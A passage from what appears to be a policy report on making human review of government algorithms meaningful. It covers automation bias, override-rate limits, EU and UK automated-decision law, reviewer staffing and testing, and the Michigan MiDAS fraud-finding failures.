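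Time pressure and fear of blame help explain why some officials rarely disagree with a machine. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. They cited a lack of time, fear of repercussions from their superiors and a belief that the system was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

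Social workers in Colorado also decided within minutes, so speed alone does not make review meaningless. Unlike the Polish clerks, they had to discuss each case as a team until they agreed, with a supervisor in the room, and nobody expected them to follow the score. Managers had trained them with examples in which the score suggested the wrong decision. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational for an individual official to defer to a machine.

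Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the court studies that judges do not rely too heavily on scores. This is a fair conclusion about American judges, who have secure authority and a tradition of independence, but extending it to job centre clerks, who have neither, would be a mistake.

### Advice from language models

The tools in these field studies produced a number, a category or a short recommendation. None was a language model, which can write a page of reasons for refusing an application. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. A fluent page of reasons may well have a stronger effect.

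Spatola's experiments give some support to this concern. People who received direct answers from an AI system came to rely on it more than people whose system helped them deliberate for themselves. When the system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors. Spatola also cites a Stanford University analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when checking the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided. The lawyer Ascher proposed much the same test for AI-drafted regulations.

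The older studies are a poor guide to how often officials will reject a language model's advice, or how often they will be right to do so, since both depend on the quality of the advice. Their findings about incentives should apply better to language models. A judge who fears blame for releasing someone will welcome a recommendation to release them, whatever software produced it, and a clerk with five minutes for each file will not read a long explanation closely.

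Language models may also reduce the advantage that made the Colorado teams useful. The county's score did not use the text of the allegation, but a language model could read it along with the rest of the file. Workers would still know things that nobody had written down, and they could judge whether another visit would help a family, which is a different question from how much danger the child is in. But software would have access to more of what workers know, so they would need better reasons to override its recommendations.

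### Forty-one policies and one objection

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by what they ask for.

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | An agency can avoid the rule by adding a nominal human |
| Stress the official's discretion | 14 | People tend to override the wrong recommendations |
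| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it, and its usual elements do not reliably improve decisions |

Green concludes that most of these policies assume an ability that people lack. He also concludes that the policies do harm by making a poor system look safe and shifting the blame for its mistakes onto junior staff. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although senior officers had chosen to use the face recognition system and the chief himself had admitted that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

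Courts have relied on the same assumption. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they also used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any decision, and that it needs a better safeguard than a judge's discretion if it does change decisions.

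Green therefore wants institutions to approve a system before officials use it. The agency would first have to show in writing that the use does not violate fundamental rights, that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgment, and that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection. If the plan relies on human oversight, the agency would also have to test whether people can provide it, first with lay people in a laboratory and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then review this justification and decide whether to approve the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology.

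Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check supports both stages of Green's proposal. The pilot exposed the model's faults, but only after years of development without a council debate on what profiling was acceptable. Under the proposal, the council would have debated this first.

But the proposal has drawbacks. While an agency gathers evidence, people keep making decisions without the tool, and Amsterdam's caseworkers and New York's bail judges made plenty of mistakes on their own. Laboratory tests could also lead an agency to reject a useful tool. Volunteers who knew nothing about the families might have gained little from the Colorado score, because its value seems to have come from combining it with what the teams already knew.

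Approval can also become outdated. The Virginia judges' use of their tool changed over the years, and a vendor may replace a model after a council has approved it. Green asks agencies to keep monitoring how staff use a system. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, goes further, proposing that important changes to a model require a new procedure and that courts defer to agencies that audit their AI systems against set standards. The two proposals could be combined, with an elected body approving a system's purpose and auditors checking its results.

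### What an override rate can reveal

British and European data protection guidance treats constant agreement with a system as a sign that the decision is really automated. Green is sceptical, arguing that an agency should improve or stop using a system that needs frequent overrides, and that asking officials to disagree more often will not make them disagree in the right cases.

The objection is sound as far as high override rates are concerned. The bail judges overrode 18 per cent of recommendations, and most of them made the results worse. But a very low rate can show that review is empty, even if nobody knows which recommendations were wrong. Reviewers cannot correct more errors than the number of recommendations they reject, so:

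share of errors corrected ≤ override rate / error rate

If 10 per cent of the Polish profiles were wrong, clerks who changed 1 per cent of all profiles could have corrected at most a tenth of the errors. An agency can calculate this limit once it has estimated the error rate by having experts re-examine a random sample of cases. A low override rate is harmless if the experts find that the software is almost always right.

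Override rates are also useful when an agency breaks them down by group. The overall rate in Kentucky would not have shown that judges were denying leniency to Black defendants more often than to white defendants with the same risk. Green also recommends this breakdown.

Agencies should not turn the override rate into a target. Officials who must reject 10 per cent of recommendations can do so at random, without looking for mistakes. In the housing benefit example, this would leave 180 errors instead of 100.

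Some tools have no override rate. The Colorado score did not recommend an action, so the teams had nothing to accept or reject. The only way for the county to learn whether the score helped was to withhold it from the teams for some families, chosen at random, and compare what happened to the children.

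## Setting up human review that can change the outcome

European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions about people. Whether a decision counts as fully automated depends largely on what the human reviewer could do, so an agency has legal as well as practical reasons to give reviewers real power to change the result.

### When a decision counts as automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Refusing someone a housing benefit has a legal effect, while sending a reminder probably has neither kind of effect. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing to assess human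 behaviour.

Article 22 permits such a decision if the person has explicitly consented, if it is necessary for a contract, or if a law authorises it. A public agency will usually need such a law, which must contain suitable safeguards. If the agency relies on consent or a contract, the person can put their point of view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

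Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017, an agency cannot escape these rules just by having an official sign each result. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must be meaningfully involved. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, describes an Austrian court case in which several practices counted in an organisation's favour. The organisation had trained its advisers to make independent assessments, kept records, discussed results with the people concerned and given them a right to an independent review.

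In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 to some credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies banks with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. The court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. Without the ruling, the bank could have argued that its clerk made the decision, and SCHUFA could have argued that it had only supplied a number.

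The same division of labour exists in government. Suppose a national fraud unit scores housing benefit recipients, and municipalities stop the payments of nearly everyone who scores above a set threshold. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the unit may be making automated decisions even though it never stops a payment. But the court did not specify what percentage of scores must be followed for the ruling to apply. If municipalities followed the score in 70 per cent of cases, the unit could not be sure whether Article 22 applied to it.

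### The fine on Uber

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and for not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. It went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarizes the decision. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and made the deactivation permanent if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while they were blocked. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, explains that the Dutch authority treated these deactivations as automated because no human had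 intervened at all.

Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

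Because the authority found no human intervention, its decision gives little guidance on how much would have been enough. Earlier lawsuits by drivers are more useful. Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that a risk team in Kraków investigated every signal of possible fraud by hand. According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, the court found in April 2023 that Uber had not shown this work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". In another driver's case, described in BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened because there had been a personal interview before the deactivation. An agency that has to defend its decisions will therefore need a record of what a person did in each case, since showing that it has a review team is not enough.

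### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new text would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The difference affects who has to act, because under a prohibition an agency breaks the law if no exception applies, even if nobody complains.

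The proposal has since lost support. Member states appeared to drop the change in a draft compromise that leaked in early 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that two committees of the European Parliament published a joint draft in June that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. They still have to settle the final text with Parliament, so the 2018 version of Article 22 remains in force for now.

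### Britain's new rules and the gap they leave

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, and requires organisations to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Article 22B keeps restrictions much like the old ones for decisions based on sensitive data. Article 22C sets out safeguards for every significant automated decision, and Article 22D lets ministers adjust the rules by regulation. Shoosmiths points out that ministers will be able to declare that particular activities do or do not count as automated decisions, which in effect lets them approve types of processing.

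The reform removes a council's incentive to involve an official before each decision. Under the old rules, doing so kept the decision outside Article 22. Now a council that uses no sensitive data can let software decide first and offer human review afterwards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, distinguishes "human involvement", which takes place while the decision is being made and determines whether it is automated, from "human intervention", which is a review of an automated decision after the affected person asks for one. Checking a random sample of decisions does not satisfy the right to human intervention, because the affected person has not asked for the check and their case may not be in the sample.

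The safeguards in Article 22C don't apply to decision support. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) notes that they don't cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the result. Suppose software stops one person's housing benefit, and an official stops another's after looking into the case and giving the software's score a lot of weight. Only the first person can demand a human review under Article 22C. The second may have a right of appeal under benefits law, but the new articles give them nothing. The SCHUFA ruling might help such a person in the EU. British courts may take account of it but don't have to follow it, because the Court of Justice issued it after Britain had left the EU.

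### The duty to inquire

Huq argues that an older principle of English public law fills part of this gap. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, decided to keep its grammar schools instead of carrying out an approved plan to replace them. It then had to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary doubted that the council could select the pupils in time, judged its decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

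The case went to the House of Lords, which was then the highest court. Lord Diplock examined whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them, so he had not informed himself adequately.

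Under Huq's argument, an official who relies on an AI recommendation must inquire into the system as well as the facts of the case. How far the inquiry must go depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the recommendation. In the earlier fraud model example, 86 per cent of flags were false. An official who stopped a benefit mainly because of a flag, without knowing this, would be missing a fact more important than almost anything in the file. An agency that had never measured how often its flags were wrong could not tell the official this.

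But the duty has limits. Courts largely let public bodies decide what to investigate. Even where further inquiries would have been sensible, courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. The legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether this test is demanding enough for AI and suggested closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test can adapt, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more important information about the system's reliability becomes to a rational decision.

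Even if the courts accept Huq's argument, the duty will not replace Article 22C. The duty governs what the agency must find out and gives the affected person no right to a fresh decision by somebody else. To enforce it, a person also has to discover that the agency used an automated system and then bring a court case, which few benefit recipients can afford. The duty may be most useful for getting agencies to test their systems before anyone sues.

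### What a reviewer needs

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be made aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so from December 2027 they will narrow the gap in the EU for benefits and policing systems that count as AI.

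For face recognition and similar systems that identify people at a distance, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt police, border and immigration authorities from it. This exception is substantial because most of the harm from false face matches described earlier came from arrests.

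The most detailed practical advice comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that organisations treat a system as though it were deciding alone if their staff rely heavily on its recommendations. It also sets out four conditions for effective oversight: reviewers need a technical means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit their role.

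Reviewers must be able to overturn a result themselves. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm. For individual cases, the ICO's draft guidance calls for reviewers with the discretion and authority to change the decision. In the housing benefit agency, the reviewer should be able to clear a flag without asking the manager responsible for the savings target.

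They also need evidence beyond the score. The ICO recommends giving reviewers the original facts that the system used and anything the affected person adds. A list of the model's inputs is not enough, because a reviewer who sees the same wrong figure as the software will probably make the same mistake. This happened with the British speed cameras, where police compared drivers' speeds with a limit the sign no longer showed. A reviewer checking a flag for undeclared income should see the payslips and be able to call the recipient.

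Where there is time, reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the system's. The EDPS suggests this as a way to detect automation bias, and the Colorado child protection teams did something similar by reading out the allegation before looking up the score. This is harder with fraud flags, because a reviewer who receives only flagged files knows the software's result before opening them. The agency could mix in files that the model did not flag and reveal the flag only after the reviewer has recorded a view. If reviewers often changed "no action" to "investigate" after seeing the flag, without finding new evidence, the software would in effect be making those decisions. The extra files would also show how much fraud the model misses.

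Training should include examples of the system's failures. The EDPS cites research in which people who encountered such failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards. Reviewers also need to know which mistakes do the most harm and how common they are. If most flags are false, a reviewer who doesn't know this may assume that a flagged recipient is probably guilty instead of expecting an innocent explanation. For judgments with no single correct answer, such as whether a penalty would cause hardship, reviewers need criteria for a good decision.

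The agency must not penalise reviewers for disagreeing with the software. The Polish job centre clerks described earlier rarely changed a profile, and the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An agency can also discourage disagreement without meaning to. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, recommends logging every override with the reasons for it. This log is useful, but if reviewers have to give reasons only when they disagree, agreeing will always be quicker. The US housing department's deregulation tool created a similar imbalance. An agency can avoid it by asking for a reason of similar length whether reviewers agree or disagree.

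Managers also influence reviewers by choosing which mistakes to investigate. If they investigate whenever a reviewer clears someone who later turns out to be a fraudster, but never when a reviewer wrongly confirms a flag, reviewers will learn to confirm flags. The EDPS recommends examining the design, workload and procedures for the causes of a failure instead of blaming the person operating the system.

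### How many reviewers it takes

These measures work only if reviewers have enough time. The fraud model flagged 5,750 housing benefit recipients, 800 correctly and 4,950 wrongly. If each flag takes 20 minutes to review, the full set would take about 1,917 hours. Ten reviewers who each have 30 hours a week for casework would need more than six weeks. The table shows the same calculation for the other thresholds used earlier.

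| Threshold | Flags | Review hours | Weeks for ten reviewers | Hours per fraudster flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15,750 | 5,250 | 17.5 | 5.8 |
| Medium | 5,750 | 1,917 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| High | 1,490 | 497 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Very high | 299 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

An agency that sets the threshold without consulting the review team's managers may therefore create a queue that the team cannot clear. At the medium threshold, the last person in the queue waits more than six weeks. The wait does little harm if the agency takes no action in the meantime, but a recipient whose payments stop on the day of the flag may fall behind with the rent before anyone opens the file. The agency should review each flag before acting on it.

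The law may also set a deadline. Suppose a British agency let the software stop the payments, and all 5,750 people asked for human intervention in the same week. The ICO's draft guidance gives the agency one month to act on each request, and two more only if the request is complex or the same person has made several. The agency would need about 15 reviewers to finish within a month. In practice it would need fewer because many people would not ask, including some innocent people who had given up or not understood the letter.

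A manager with ten reviewers could instead cut the time for each file to five minutes, and the team would finish in about a week and a half. Five minutes may be enough to notice that the software has confused two people with the same name, but rarely to reach an employer who can explain an odd payslip. Even 20 minutes is probably too short to review a recipient who has had several jobs in a year.

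### What careful-looking review can leave behind

Suppose the ten reviewers confirm all 800 correct flags and clear 40 per cent of the false ones. They clear 1,980 innocent people, which is well worth doing. But the agency still acts against 2,970 innocent people and 800 fraudsters, so 79 per cent of the people it acts against are innocent, compared with 86 per cent without any review.

The result improves slowly at first because there are so many false flags. The next table assumes that reviewers never clear a fraudster by mistake.

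| False flags cleared | Innocent people still affected | Share of actions that hit innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,950 | 86% |
| 40% | 2,970 | 79% |
| 80% | 990 | 55% |
| 95% | 248 | 24% |
| 99% | 50 | 6% |

For at least half of the agency's actions to be correct, its reviewers must clear about 84 per cent of the false flags. They might manage this if the flags have obvious explanations, such as a misread date, but will find it much harder if the recipient has to prove something that left no record.

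The override rate would not reveal the problem. A team could clear 1,980 of 5,750 flags at random and report a 34 per cent override rate, which would look like vigorous review.

An external audit cited by the EDPS found that in 95 per cent of cases, police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. That figure alone does not show whether the officers deferred to the system or checked each case and agreed with it. To find out, an auditor would need to know which recommendations were wrong and whether the officers followed them.

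### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Airports test baggage screeners with software that inserts realistic images of weapons and other threats into the X-ray pictures of some bags at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether they spotted the threat. The EDPS recommends this technique, called threat image projection, to keep overseers alert when real errors are rare. The ICO's toolkit suggests a similar technique called "mystery shopping", in which testers give reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewers' input is meaningful.

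The housing benefit agency could run such a test with closed cases. Two experienced caseworkers would first examine each case independently, and the agency would keep only those in which both found that the recipient had done nothing wrong. It would then change the names, attach a false flag and put the cases in the ordinary queue. Reviewers would know that the agency ran such tests, but not which cases were tests. The computer system would have to intercept the results so that nobody received a letter about an invented case.

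Suppose the agency plants 200 such errors and reviewers catch 90 of them, or 45 per cent. A different set of 200 cases would have produced a slightly different result, so the agency also needs a margin of error. For a share *p* measured on *n* cases, the usual 95 per cent margin is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.45 and *n* = 200, the margin is 0.069, or about 7 percentage points. The true catch rate therefore probably lies between 38 and 52 per cent. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take nearly 1,060 planted cases and more than 350 hours of reviewers' time.

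A test of this size can measure the team's performance but is too small to rank individual reviewers fairly. If each of the ten reviewers receives 20 of the planted cases, the catch rate of someone who catches 9 has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. A manager who fired the lowest scorer could easily be punishing bad luck. Reviewers who fear the test may also start rejecting every flag that looks at all doubtful.

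The agency therefore has to plant correct flags as well, because a reviewer who rejects every flag would get a perfect score on a test that contained only errors. Suppose the agency adds 200 cases of proven fraud and reviewers wrongly clear 20 of them, or 10 per cent. If reviewers performed the same way on the real queue, about 720 of the 800 fraudsters and about 2,720 of the 4,950 innocent people would stay flagged. About 79 per cent of the actions would still be against innocent people. Even if the catch rate were 52 per cent, the top of the margin, the figure would be 77 per cent.

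Reviewers may recognise planted cases, perhaps because an invented recipient never answers the telephone. Cases on which two experts agree are also likely to be clearer than average, so the test may overstate the team's accuracy. And the method works only where a right answer exists. For the hardship waiver, the agency can instead have two people decide the same case independently. How often they disagree will show how much a recipient's result depends on who decides the case, although two people who agree may both be wrong.

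### Choosing between more review and fewer flags

Once an agency has measured how well its reviewers perform, it can compare ways to protect more innocent people. The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important decisions. The second reviewer can examine the case after the first or separately at the same time. Working separately prevents the second reviewer from simply following the first. Victoria's phone-camera programme already uses separate judgments.

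The table compares adding a second reviewer with raising the threshold. It uses the test results, with numbers of people rounded to the nearest ten. With two reviewers, the agency acts only if both confirm the flag. The calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated and that they do equally well at both thresholds.

| Arrangement | Review hours | Fraudsters affected | Innocent people affected | Innocent share |
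|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium threshold, one reviewer | 1,917 | 720 | 2,720 | 79% |
| Medium threshold, two reviewers | 3,833 | 650 | 1,500 | 70% |
| High threshold, one reviewer | 497 | 450 | 540 | 55% |

Adding a second reviewer spares about 1,220 innocent people but doubles the work. The real gain would probably be smaller, because two people with the same training and the same file tend to miss the same things. Raising the threshold spares about 2,180 innocent people and takes only a quarter of the original hours, but the agency misses about 270 fraudsters it would otherwise have acted against.

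The agency could use the hours it saves for longer reviews. With the original 1,917 hours and only 1,490 flags, reviewers would have 77 minutes for each file instead of 20, enough to call the recipient and wait for a missing payslip. The agency would need another round of planted cases to test whether the extra time raised the catch rate.

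## Notice, explanation and appeal

Even with a high threshold and a reviewer for every flag, the housing benefit agency would act against about 540 innocent people. What happens to them depends on contestability, an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed.

### What a person needs in order to object

Suppose one of the 540 is a waiter whose employer reported his April wages twice. The agency's records show 1,800 euros instead of 900, so the software flags him for undeclared income, and a reviewer who cannot reach the restaurant confirms the flag.

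The waiter needs to know that software picked him out. Otherwise he may assume an official has looked into his affairs, and he has little reason to suspect a duplicated record. He also needs the facts the agency relied on. A letter about "undeclared income" gives him nothing to check, whereas a list of payments would show the same wages twice. The agency's reasons must include the rule that connects those facts to the result. If it accuses him of fraud, it should also explain why it thinks he acted deliberately, because a wrong figure alone does not show that.

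He then needs time to find his payslip, and perhaps help writing a reply. The agency should suspend the penalty until someone has considered that reply, or he may fall behind on his rent while he waits to prove that he owes nothing.

Finally, the waiter's objection has to reach somebody who can change both the result and the rule behind it. A tribunal can cancel his debt, but if the software keeps counting duplicate reports, it will flag somebody else for the same reason.

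### How Michigan's computer found fraud

In Michigan, an automated system called MiDAS failed on nearly all of these points between 2013 and 2015. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession, and auditors had found that it may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired contractors to build MiDAS to check eligibility and catch fraud, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

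The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how MiDAS compared employers' wage reports with benefit claims and sent the claimant a questionnaire when they didn't match. Claimants who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and those who used the post had 14. If no answer came, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency.

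Claimants who did answer could also be found to have committed intentional fraud, because certain multiple-choice options led to that finding even if the claimant indicated that the mistake was not deliberate. The system, which the judge called "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", followed decision trees and could not determine what anyone had intended. The agency supplied the trees, and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, programmed them.

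MiDAS then billed the claimant for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS began collecting the debt, first from tax refunds. If those did not cover it, the agency took part of the person's wages.

Many of the mismatches came from averaging, the same error as in Robodebt. The agency spread wages evenly over a 13-week quarter, so someone who lost a job halfway through and then claimed benefits appeared to have worked while claiming. Another contractor, CSG, had recommended this method for cases where the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures.

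CSG had also advised that an examiner review each decision the system recommended, although an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. The agency instead let the system decide many cases alone.

### Accusations that people never saw

The agency replaced its old fraud questionnaire with one that left out the facts behind the accusation and did not warn people that silence would lead to a finding of fraud. CSG had recommended clearer wording but had also suggested removing answers that let claimants explain an overpayment as a mistake.

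After a finding of fraud, the agency sent claimants two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. It explained in one of them why it thought it had overpaid, but it did not explain in either why it thought the claimant had acted intentionally. It also did not mention in either that people with a good reason could appeal late.

Patti Jo Cahoo, who had chosen to receive notices electronically, stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account ten months later, and in May 2015 it charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and ignoring letters on her account because she was no longer seeking benefits. Kristen Mendyk's notices went to her old address, and the state took almost $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages. She acknowledged that she should have updated her address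 and said she had misreported her earnings by mistake. She later signed a court settlement admitting fraud.

Claimants were therefore sometimes at fault. But an agency that treats a failure to reply as proof of fraud needs to be sure that the claimant received the accusation, and mail to Mendyk had been coming back undelivered since 2014.

Grant Bauserman objected in time and still had money taken, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). In December 2014 the agency told him that he owed $19,910. He protested online, but the office responsible for hearings sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. The agency did not conclude until September that he had been entitled to his benefits all along, and it then returned the money. Carr reports that other people lost their homes or went bankrupt.

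### How often the findings were wrong

A widely quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from the state's first review of cases that MiDAS had decided alone, in which the state overturned 20,965 of 22,427 findings (Associated Press, 2017). The agency later reviewed every fraud penalty from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final results.

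| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The investigators' findings were more accurate, but almost half were still wrong. Staff could use the same decision trees as the computer, so involving them did not guarantee an independent judgment.

A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. In most cases, according to the agency, people had received too much but had not intended to commit fraud. That distinction matters because the penalty for fraud is up to four times the debt. The agency also reversed some findings because evidence was missing. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim account of the investigators' cases,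 attributes 72 per cent of reversals to averaged wages. The agency reversed such a finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. A few of these people may have committed fraud that the agency could not prove.

### Nine years of litigation

The agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases in August 2015, after staff warned its director that the system was finding fraud too often. The federal Labor Department then concluded that the practice had broken federal rules. An agency lawyer, Stephen Geskey, later testified that he had recommended against the decision trees and that nobody had acted on his advice, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

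To settle a federal lawsuit, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the findings. The agency refunded more than $20.8 million. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

Compensation for the wider harm took longer. Bauserman and others had sued in 2015 on behalf of everyone affected. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022). People who had lost money earlier were too late to claim, even if they had not known who was responsible.

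In 2022 the same court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, or fair procedure before the government takes someone's property. Three judges dissented, two of them arguing that only the legislature could create such a claim. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024. MiDAS had accused around 40,000 people. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that about 3,200 of them will share the money and that, according to their lawyer, every recipient will get more than they lost.

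Cahoo and other claimants sued the contractors and individual officials in a separate federal case. The trial judge found that the forms did not adequately tell people that the agency was accusing them of fraud. But in 2023 an appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated "clearly established law" (Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023)). Under this standard, the first officials to automate a decision in a new way are the hardest to hold personally liable, because no court has yet ruled on the method.

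### What American courts have required

American courts decide how much procedure the government owes a person mainly by using a test from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government. A secret formula makes the risk of a mistake hard to judge, and courts have disagreed about what to do.

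In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that he could not challenge his risk score because the company behind it kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence and replied that he could check the questionnaire answers and public records that went into the score. Checking them would help someone whose criminal record contained an error, but not someone whose correct record the formula had weighted badly. The court also required written warnings for judges, including that the method was secret and that the score described groups of offenders, not individuals.

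Houston's school district rated teachers with a commercial model that estimated their effect on pupils' test scores, and it could dismiss those who scored badly. The teachers could not recalculate their scores because the vendor treated the method as a trade secret. Correcting one teacher's data would also have meant rerunning the model for the whole district, which could have changed other teachers' scores. In 2017, a federal judge held that the teachers had no meaningful way to check for mistakes and let their due-process claim go to trial. He did not think the vendor had to reveal its method, because the district could stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The district later settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

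In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged the formula that Idaho used to set their Medicaid care budgets. The state at first refused to disclose it. When the claimants' experts were able to examine it, they found that it rested on poor data. In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process. He also found fault with the notices and ordered the state to ensure that people had suitable help with appeals. Many of these adults could hardly have checked a statistical formula on their own, even with a clear explanation.

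Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar case from West Virginia. A contractor's secret algorithm cut a disabled woman's Medicaid funds from $130,000 to $72,000, too little for her to stay in her family home. The court objected that nobody had disclosed which factors the algorithm used or given reasons for her result.

The Wisconsin court allowed more secrecy partly because a judge could also rely on other information. That reasoning holds only if the judge actually uses that information. Where an agency nearly always follows a score, the person being scored needs to be able to check the inputs and also to know what the formula did with them.

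### Explanation and trade secrets in Europe

In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on a dispute over a mobile phone contract that cost 10 euros a month. An operator in Austria had refused the contract to a woman, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information that suggested her credit was very good. It said it had given certain data about her equal weight, and it refused to reveal more, citing trade secrets.

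The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a real right to an explanation, because nobody can contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty.

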